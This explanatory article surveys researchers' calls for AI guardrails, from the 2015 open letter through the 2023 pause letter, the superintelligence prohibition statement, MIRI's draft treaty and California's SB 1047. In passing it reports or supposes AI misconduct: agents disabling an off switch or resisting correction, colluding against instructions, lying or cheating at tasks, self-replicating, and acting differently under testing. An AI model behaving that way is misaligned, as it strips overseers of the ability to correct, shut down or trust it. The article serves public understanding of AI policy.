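# Researchers' calls for AI guardrails and the debate over which risks come first

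## Why AI researchers began asking for safety rules

Since 2023, many of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly asked for guardrails on the most advanced systems. Guardrails are rules, technical limits or oversight, whether legally required or voluntary, meant to keep the development and use of AI safe. Some of these researchers want governments to ban certain systems, while others would start with a requirement to report accidents. Researchers of equal standing disagree, either because they think the harm AI already does should be addressed first or because they think fears of catastrophe are misplaced.

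The press covered the warnings largely because of who gave them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, which Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, likens to a Nobel Prize for computing. ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) says they won it for breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". A neural network is a mathematical model, loosely patterned on the brain, that learns from examples, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on it. Reporters could therefore present Hinton and Bengio as inventors warning against their own invention. LeCun reached nearly the opposite conclusion, so readers cannot use the prize to decide whom to believe.

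Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had authority because he and Peter Norvig wrote the standard textbook on AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for early research on biased AI systems, is on the other side of the argument. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) count her among the prominent critics of the preoccupation with human extinction.

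### The terms of the debate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it no longer is. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, abusive imagery, surveillance and lost work. Deceptive imagery is another example. In April 2023, Prakash reports, the Republican National Committee in the United States published AI-made scenes of China invading Taiwan and banks failing after a re-election of President Joe Biden, none of which had happened.

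Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, comparably grave loss of humanity's future, such as a tyranny from which people could never recover. Writers on both sides use the term loosely. Swoboda and colleagues found that "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" are used interchangeably, and they note that the worry in the current debate is nearly always extinction.

AI might bring that about in two main ways. One is accident or misuse. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than any known weapon. The experiment shows that a useful system can become dangerous with little change, though it produced only designs, which are a long way from weapons, let alone extinction.

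The other route is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The argument for taking it seriously starts from the difficulty of stating exactly what we want a machine to do. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food did too. Staying switched on and gathering resources will help a machine reach whatever goal it has. Resisting correction would then help a machine pursue a badly stated goal. An AI agent told to finish a job, for example, might disable its own off switch because it can't finish the job while switched off. The last step supposes an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that would follow if AI systems came to improve their successors with little human help. The mathematician Irving John Good described the idea in 1965. After such a rise, people would probably lose any contest with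 the machine.

Any step in the argument could be wrong, and a critic needs to refute only one. But the middle steps are no longer purely speculative. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, describes recently released AI agents that colluded with each other against explicit instructions.

### From the 2015 letter to ChatGPT

The early appeals were for more research. On 11 January 2015 (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale threats from new technology, published an open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial". According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the first signatories were over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. The letter, which the institute hosts as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended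 more work on making AI systems "do what we want them to do". It came with a list of research topics and mentioned no law, regulator or limit on what anyone might build.

Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Russell all signed, as did the physicist Stephen Hawking and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. The text was so general that they had little to disagree about.

Two years later the institute brought researchers together for a conference at Asilomar in California and drew up a list of principles. According to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*, a principle made the final list only if 90 percent of the scientists there agreed with it. The final list, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), has 23 entries. Several cover near-term issues, such as people's control over their personal data and the danger of an arms race in autonomous weapons. Others cover much longer-term risks.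 Under principle 21, planning for catastrophic and existential risks must be "commensurate with their expected impact", and under principle 22, systems able to improve or copy themselves rapidly "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

The principles are worded like rules, but they name nobody to impose the strict measures and set no penalty for a developer who ignores them. Principle 5 asks teams to cooperate so that none cuts corners on safety, which leaves the matter to the teams.

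OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By January 2023 more than 100 million people were using it, according to Shani Murray of UC Irvine. GPT-4 followed in March, and within days the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, this time asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton did not sign the pause letter. On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that he had left Google, where he had worked since the company bought his start-up in 2013. He left partly because of his age, 75, and partly so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", as quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He denied at the time that he had left to attack Google, a common version of the story, and said that the company had acted very responsibly.

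Hinton said he had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer thought so. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, sets out his reasoning. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and by Hinton's figures the technology under ChatGPT has a trillion at most. Yet he said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He inferred that these systems might have a better way of learning than the brain does. One objection is that they need vastly more data than a person ever sees, but Hinton replied that a system already trained can pick up new things very quickly.

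Hinton's second argument was that AI models can share knowledge faster than people, who have to teach each other slowly. Many copies of one model can run on different computers, and "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it", he said in a talk that Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He also gave a version of the loss-of-control argument, saying that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon find that getting more control helps with almost any of them.

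Hinton had much less to say about remedies, and in the talk that Brown covers he admitted that he had no "nice, simple solution". He told the *Times* that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". Hamilton reports that Hinton also suggested an agreement on weaponised AI like the Chemical Weapons Convention, and points out that this treaty did not prevent what were likely chlorine and sarin attacks in Syria. Hinton thought that stopping AI development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect it while Google competes with Microsoft and the United States with China.

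Bengio's change took longer, and he has described it in more detail. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he had known the arguments for years. He read Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before publication and followed its reasoning about machines whose aims differ from ours, but human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. He was already concerned about other harms in those years. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he recalls speaking about discrimination and the concentration of power, and he helped write the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI.

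When ChatGPT appeared, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then showed progress at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. The improvement probably came from more computing power and more or better data, not a new principle. If so, human-level AI might be close. He changed his estimate for its arrival to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence, and signed the pause letter. After reading more safety research, he concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable.

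Bengio also tries to explain why he took so long to change his mind. He says researchers want to believe that their work does good, so they find comfort in reassuring arguments. Writing again in October 2026, he calls this "motivated reasoning" and says he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. That may well be true of him, but it is weaker as an argument about AI, because explaining why people would resist a frightening conclusion does not show that the conclusion is true. People who did not change their minds had access to the same chatbots that changed his, and Bengio grants that biases most likely still affect his own thinking.

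Bengio draws a lesson about caution from the history of physics. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 percent and thought the cautious course was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and prepare. Bengio concludes that scientists should avoid claims the evidence cannot support, but that people making decisions may have to act before the evidence is in. Researchers who agree on the odds can therefore still disagree about what caution requires.

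### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a collective declaration of these worries, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the AI extinction statement, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included professors from Chinese universities, climate scientists, a member of the US Congress and Bill Gates. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leader from Meta, where LeCun worked, had signed.

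The presence of the executives made some observers suspicious, since a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. The headline of a Los Angeles Times report, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy. That could explain why some people signed, but not why many others did who had no AI product to sell, especially academics, as Swoboda and colleagues also point out.

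The statement proposed no measures, gave no probability or date, and did not say who should act. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the press release that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place", and he mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks to be dealt with at the same time, but none of this is in the sentence people signed. Even its comparisons suggest different responses, because governments try to contain nuclear weapons with treaties and inspections, and prepare for pandemics with disease surveillance and vaccines. Someone who wanted a worldwide ban could sign the statement, and so could the head of a company training the next model. Later appeals tried to answer the question of what should be done.

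### What an open letter can show

Much of the evidence about what researchers want comes from letters like these. They are easy to overinterpret because a signature shows that someone agreed to the text, but not why.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec approached the first hundred signatories of the 2023 pause letter and interviewed a sample who agreed to talk. The interviewees read and approved the account of their views. According to MIT News, citing a report in *Wired*, relatively few were worried about AI as a looming threat to humanity, although the public had taken the letter that way. Such a sample cannot represent all the signatories, but it shows that people with quite different fears can sign the same letter.

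Signatures also don't show what share of a field agrees, because open letters don't record how many researchers read the text and declined to sign. The totals also include non-experts. One tally on the Future of Life Institute's page for the Asilomar principles lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, who make up about two-thirds of the total. Some signatures may be fake, a concern Zvi mentions about the pause letter in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, which addresses forgery but doesn't show how many researchers declined. Surveys of experts come closer to measuring the share who agree, but they have their own problems.

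The May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI showed at least that the worry was not limited to outsiders, since two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award signed it. Letters that seek broad support have to limit their concrete demands, because each one gives someone a reason not to sign.

Researchers have since taken five broad positions, some making concrete demands and others arguing against them. One group wants companies to stop building the most advanced AI, either for a fixed period or until scientists agree that it can be done safely. Another wants binding national laws for AI developers, plus binding international limits and a shared oversight body. Some people inside the AI companies argue for a slower pace while their employers keep building. Gebru and others want present harms addressed first. Others, of whom LeCun is the best known, think the fear of catastrophe is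 overstated.

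## The case for halting or prohibiting the most advanced AI

Researchers who want companies to stop building the most advanced AI mostly reason from three claims: companies are trying to build superintelligence, nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, and a failure of control could be permanent. If all three are true, they argue, companies should stop at least until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a detailed version of this argument, followed by a draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence.

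Many companies have announced the goal, so few people dispute that they are trying to reach it. It is less clear whether they will succeed soon. Scher and colleagues point out that within five years AI went from failing to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. They also cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. An intelligence explosion might then take only months or a few years.

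The claim about control rests on how developers make AI models. A programmer can find the faulty line in ordinary software and rewrite it. An AI model's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which an automated training process adjusts. Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights or write a chosen goal into them. Despite developers' efforts, users can still get models to produce forbidden material, and the models sometimes lie or cheat at tasks. This is good evidence that current training methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence that better methods won't arrive in time. On that point, Scher and colleagues offer only what they call "general intuitions".

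Advocates of a halt think humanity would probably survive AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass surveillance. They consider a system able to disempower people permanently different because engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, and the first serious failure of such a system could leave nobody able to try again. The system might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't include human survival.

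The case for a halt does not depend on catastrophe being likely. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. But the argument assumes that superintelligence could arrive, and the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein told her followers that it isn't coming at all, according to Common Dreams.

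### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked for much less than this argument seems to require. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly.

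The signatories did not define "more powerful" or explain how anyone would verify the pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) refers instead to models "larger than GPT-4". This is a different test, because a small model with better training can outperform a large one, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size. The institute did make clear that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or for the withdrawal of products already on the market.

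During the pause, the companies and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts were to audit compliance. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months looks short for a problem that the signatories believed nobody could yet solve, although the words "at least" left room for an extension.

The letter also lists measures for policymakers and developers to work on at the same time, none of which depends on a pause. The signatories wanted new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, and watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic. Developers would face audits, certification and liability for harm. Governments would pay for technical safety research and for institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption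 from AI.

The companies did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March, and the total later reached 31,810. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented at the time of the report. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, later founded his own AI company, xAI, as TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* notes. Gebru and other researchers concerned with present harms, whose work the letter cites, objected that the letter directed attention to hypothetical dangers.

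OpenAI had written that at some point the most advanced efforts might need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use. The signatories quoted this and replied, "That point is now." This difference over timing helps to explain why the companies carried on, since a company can sincerely favour a limit later and never decide that the time has come, especially while its competitors are still training models.

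### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 800 people had signed it by its release, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025).

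The Statement covers fewer systems than the 2023 pause letter, which would have stopped anyone from training a successor to GPT-4 during the pause. Under the Statement, companies could still train new models as long as none of them counted as superintelligence. The prohibition has no minimum or maximum length, so it could last longer than the pause.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed. The institute had also sought support well outside computing. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, once an adviser to Donald Trump, alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry and Meghan signed too. The list shows that opponents of superintelligence come from both the left and the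 right, but it is little evidence on the technical question, on which most of these people have no special knowledge.

By November 2025 the Center for AI Safety was reporting more than 50,000 signatures. In late July 2026 the Statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. About a week later the Future of Life Institute's main site showed 134,015, a difference that a week's growth is unlikely to explain.

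### Lifting the ban, and knowing what it covers

The Statement does not specify who would decide when scientists agree. A government could appoint a panel, but the choice of members would largely determine the answer, since Bengio and LeCun already disagree about the danger. Researchers at the AI companies know the systems best, but they also have the most to gain from approval.

The panel would also be short of evidence. Scientists normally test a technology before they agree that it is safe, but a full test here would mean building the forbidden system, so they would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker AI. Bengio's comment on the Statement raises the standard to one that few useful technologies could meet, because he wants AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through their own faults or through malicious use.

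An honest panel might therefore never agree, and the prohibition could last indefinitely. Supporters can accept this, because they think developers should have to prove safety before they build. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* quotes Russell, who wrote that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. His reading makes it resemble the approval of new medicines, except that the Statement doesn't specify which regulator would judge a developer's system or by what standard.

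The Statement also does not specify which countries' publics must buy in, how large a majority is needed or how to measure it. In a poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

A law would also have to define superintelligence before it exists. The Statement's preamble describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", whereas the press release uses the word "most", so a system could meet one definition but not the other. Some supporters include the danger in the definition. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describes swarms of AI systems that "no human can control". If superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, the Statement's first condition, that scientists agree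 it will be built controllably, can never be met.

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No court could safely test for that, so under their treaty, members would presume that any developer who breaks its limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. The limits apply to computing power because it can be measured before training, whereas nobody can confidently predict at that stage what a new model will be able to do. In practice, a ban on superintelligence becomes a ban on large training runs, including many that would have produced nothing dangerous.

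### MIRI's draft treaty

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A technical body would handle inspections and propose changes to the rules.

The central limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, which people could otherwise continue to use.

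These limits are below the amount of compute companies already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the proposed ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous.

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues measure computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Within 120 days, members would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At realistic efficiency, these chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a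 small hidden cluster would be a poor way to cheat.

Verification would begin with finding existing chips through sales records, electricity use and intelligence work. Inspectors would then follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. At the data centre, inspectors would use cameras and power measurements to check what the chips were doing, and could rerun declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would prevent training but still allow finished models to run, because training needs much faster connections.

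Any member could request an inspection of a suspected secret site, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own intelligence operations and by offering asylum to whistleblowers, which might expose a violation but would not give inspectors access to the site.

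Limits on chips would also fail if researchers kept finding ways to get the same results from fewer of them. The computation required for a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for four years, 16 hidden H100s could do in about nine days what now takes them two years. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI and into better AI chips, while permitting work on applications such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make the limits last.

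If a state continued prohibited AI development, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its AI projects or destroy the hardware by military force. The treaty would therefore authorise attacks that could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues recognise the danger of escalation and require such attacks to be necessary and proportionate, but each state would largely judge for itself whether its attacks met that standard.

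### Objections and replies

One objection to a halt is that if American companies stop, Chinese companies may catch up and overtake them. Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They estimate that the United States would lose its lead over the nearest Chinese company around six months into a pause, and that a pact between the two countries alone would fail when the next competitor caught up, probably within a couple of years. They therefore want a pact that includes everyone. Miotti similarly wants a national ban combined with agreements to prevent and deter development elsewhere.

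Supporters also argue that the race to build superintelligence is not worth winning, because a superintelligence nobody can control would threaten its makers as much as anyone else. This argument is persuasive only to people who already accept that superintelligence cannot be controlled. A government that expects to control it would see an enormous advantage in building it first, and would worry most about a rival with the same expectation.

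Past arms treaties have had mixed success. The naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922, and American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. Yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by MIRI's own reasoning even one failure with superintelligence would be unacceptable. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War arms treaties.

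The objection that nobody could check compliance is weakest for giant data centres, which are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, but the limit they propose is 16. Secret research would be even harder to detect, because a few people with ordinary computers might develop an entirely different kind of AI.

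A halt becomes harder to verify the longer it is delayed, because it is easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that an existing model isn't doing forbidden research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI was not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. By September 2026 the Future of Life Institute's policy director was asking for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI (Brakel 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*). If AI systems can do that research themselves, inspectors would have to watch how companies use their existing models as well as what they train.

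**A pause postpones benefits.** Optimists hope superintelligence would cure diseases and help solve climate change. Supporters of a halt answer that narrower tools can provide much of this, and the MIRI draft includes exemptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Scher and colleagues still list lost benefits among the drawbacks of their plan, but they argue that humanity can recover from a delay and not from extinction. That is true of humanity as a whole, but not of patients who die waiting for a treatment. How much weight the lost benefits deserve depends on the odds of catastrophe and on how much narrower tools can deliver, both of which are unknown.

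**Computing power accumulates during a pause.** If companies stop training but chipmakers keep producing, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends, as developers use several years' worth of new chips and ideas at once. A gradual advance might have given people more time to notice problems. This is a serious objection to the 2023 letter, which called for tracking computing power but not limiting it. The MIRI draft addresses the objection by restricting research on chips and algorithms and allowing the council to cap chip production. The draft still leaves a large stock of chips in place, so a country that quit the treaty could move quickly. Destroying the chips and factories might force that country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but people would also lose the use of today's AI.

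A decades-long halt may also be unnecessary if AI systems can work out how to make their successors safe. Anthropic has a research team working on this approach. Scher and colleagues reply that people would first need AI capable enough to solve the problem and safe enough to trust with it, and that an AI that is better at research is also more dangerous. They grant that the approach might work but think it reckless to depend on it.

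Another worry is that a government able to track chips and monitor researchers could abuse those powers. MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. But that comparison depends on someone building a superintelligence and controlling it. If nobody is about to, the treaty would create new surveillance powers to prevent something that wasn't going to happen.

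### Where supporters stood in late 2026

Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that no government had the will to adopt their treaty, and proposed starting with smaller steps to build trust. A year later, the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace, and people who wanted a halt reacted in different ways. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" and that only a worldwide prohibition would. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the executives' calls but also wanted practical solutions.

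Miotti's position follows if researchers could not solve the problem of control in the extra time a slowdown would give them. If they might solve it with several more years of work, slowing down could help a great deal. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, from online video makers, made the milder demand, with a petition for "a global slowdown through international agreements." The Center for AI Safety planned to deliver the petition to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

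In November, Meta's chief AI officer warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that the officer had not offered to slow down. Common Dreams reports that Fithian instead proposed stopping the training of new frontier models at once and negotiating a deal with China. Leo McKee-Reid, who heads an AI safety start-up, supported a temporary global pause. By then, legislators in Washington and London had introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

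Hinton and Bengio had also made a more modest request. In October they joined more than 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set standards for containment, which means isolating AI systems under test, and to record each failure, according to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. This request is compatible with support for a ban, since a record of failures would be useful whether or not governments ever agree to one.

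## The case for binding national rules on AI developers

Some researchers who have called for a halt have also proposed rules that would let developers build more capable AI if they first convinced a regulator that it was safe. Under such a law, the regulator would judge one system at a time, so developers would not have to wait for scientists to agree about superintelligence as a whole, as they would under a general prohibition.

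### The 2023 Senate testimony

Bengio and Russell argued for binding national rules before a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, eight weeks after the extinction statement. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) explains that the harm an AI system can do depends on who has access to it, whether it acts as its operators intend, how capable it is and how much it can affect the world. Bengio proposed controls on each. Companies and people would need licences to access highly capable systems, much as only qualified pilots may fly passenger jets. Independent auditors would assess the potential for harm. Developers would register advanced models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and governments would limit what highly capable systems could do on the internet.

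He also wanted developers to document their safety analysis before training a system, before releasing it and for as long as it was in use. He proposed a ban on systems with dangerous capabilities, enforced through criminal law. He also suggested strict requirements or bans on highly advanced AI built with methods that may lead a system to form goals of its own, until there was clear evidence of safety. His example was reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful actions. Companies now use it to train their leading models, so a strict version of this rule would stop much of their current work.

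In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) based his case for regulating AI on how governments regulate medicines, aircraft and nuclear power, where the provider has to show that a product meets safety criteria before selling it. If a provider can't show this, he wrote, "so be it". But he conceded that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence.

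Russell therefore proposed a list of unacceptable behaviours. A provider would have to withdraw a system immediately if it copied itself, broke into other computers, gave guidance on making biological weapons or defamed real people. ChatGPT had already invented accusations against real people, including an Australian mayor, so the defamation rule would probably have taken it off the market. Russell expected such pressure to make companies do more research on predictable and controllable AI, but he did not claim that a system that met the rules would be safe.

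Russell also asked for a new agency with the power to write rules, because Congress could not pass laws fast enough. The European Union had not foreseen language models when it began drafting its AI Act, and had to add a whole section on them to the draft. But Russell warned the senators that no government agency could match the resources going into these systems (FedScoop, 2023). An agency might therefore lack the means to prove that a system is dangerous, which is a practical reason to make companies prove that their systems are safe.

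### The measures in the *Science* paper

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) developed these ideas into a fuller plan. The journal *Science* published the paper in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Several of the measures would give governments information they lack. Developers of frontier AI would have to register key facts about their models and training data, and regulators would monitor the use of supercomputers. Otherwise, a company could build a dangerous system before anyone in government knew it existed. Developers would also have to report incidents so that others could avoid repeating them, and the law would protect employees from retaliation if they reported an accident their company tried to hide.

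Under the plan, frontier developers would have to admit outside auditors from the start of a model's development. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, governments mostly relied on companies to report the results of voluntary or loosely specified tests shortly before release. A company could choose easy tests, or discover a problem only after announcing a launch date. The auditors would work on site, examine the model's internal workings and train it further themselves, because a model that fails a dangerous task may succeed after a little more training, and a criminal could train it too.

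The burden of proof would fall on developers, who would have to write a safety case, a structured argument that identifies what could go wrong and gives evidence that the risk is acceptable. Safety cases are used in aviation and for medical devices, and are meant to keep regulators from treating a system as safe merely because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. The weakness is that the company writes the argument and knows the system better than anyone checking it. Bengio and colleagues would have governments set the acceptable level of risk, hire experts to examine each case and hold developers liable for false claims. Liability might discourage carelessness, but it would not help after a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer or left nobody to bring a lawsuit.

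Licensing would apply only to exceptionally capable future systems, such as AI that could evade human control. Governments would need the power to refuse permission to develop such a system, halt work on it and require security good enough to stop hackers working for a foreign state. These powers are meant to prevent a reckless company from building the system and anyone from stealing it. Small, predictable models and low-risk academic research would face few formalities.

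Bengio and colleagues also called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They worried that safety research would fall too far behind, since only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with it. In April 2026 Hinton still put safety at "maybe one percent" of work on AI, according to Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026). A quota would be hard to enforce. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could meet much of the target by relabelling existing work.

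### How a capability trigger works

Legislators don't know how fast AI will advance. If they write strict rules now, they may burden harmless systems, but if they wait, they may be too late. Bengio and colleagues propose requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about the future can agree on such a rule, because sceptics expect it never to apply.

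Suppose a law treats self-replication as a red line, a behaviour forbidden whatever its benefits. Auditors put a new model on an isolated network and tell it to copy itself to a second computer and keep running there without help. The model succeeds in eight of 100 tests, which exceeds the regulator's trigger of five.

The developer must now shut down every running copy, inform the regulator and protect the model's weights against theft, and it may not release the model. These duties apply without any new vote by legislators. Russell's testimony included a similar duty for providers to have a shutdown mechanism that demonstrably works and to use it if a system replicates itself.

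To release the model later, the developer would have to submit a safety case. It might show that further training had removed the behaviour and that monitoring would catch any new attempt. Auditors would repeat the test and try to undo the fix. The regulator could allow release, under conditions, only if the model stayed below the trigger.

A good result is harder to interpret than a bad one. If the model had failed all 100 times, the auditors still could not confidently rule out a 3 percent success rate, because a model with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of failing 100 times in a row. A 3 percent success rate would be far too high for a company running thousands of copies. Bengio and colleagues therefore want large safety margins, so a regulator might set the trigger at five successes instead of 50.

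More trials would reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't help if the model behaved differently because it was being tested, as Bengio and colleagues warn advanced AI might. They also admit that rigorous risk assessment for frontier systems is an unsolved problem, so a law could require it before anyone knows how to do it well. Until laws are ready, they want companies to publish "if-then" commitments, which state what a company will do if its tests reveal a particular capability.

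### California's SB 1047

California came close to adopting a mild version of these ideas in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, have a way to shut it down and write a safety plan. The plan had to address "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

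Developers would also have needed an outside audit every year from 2026. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, and they would have been barred from punishing employees who reported dangers.
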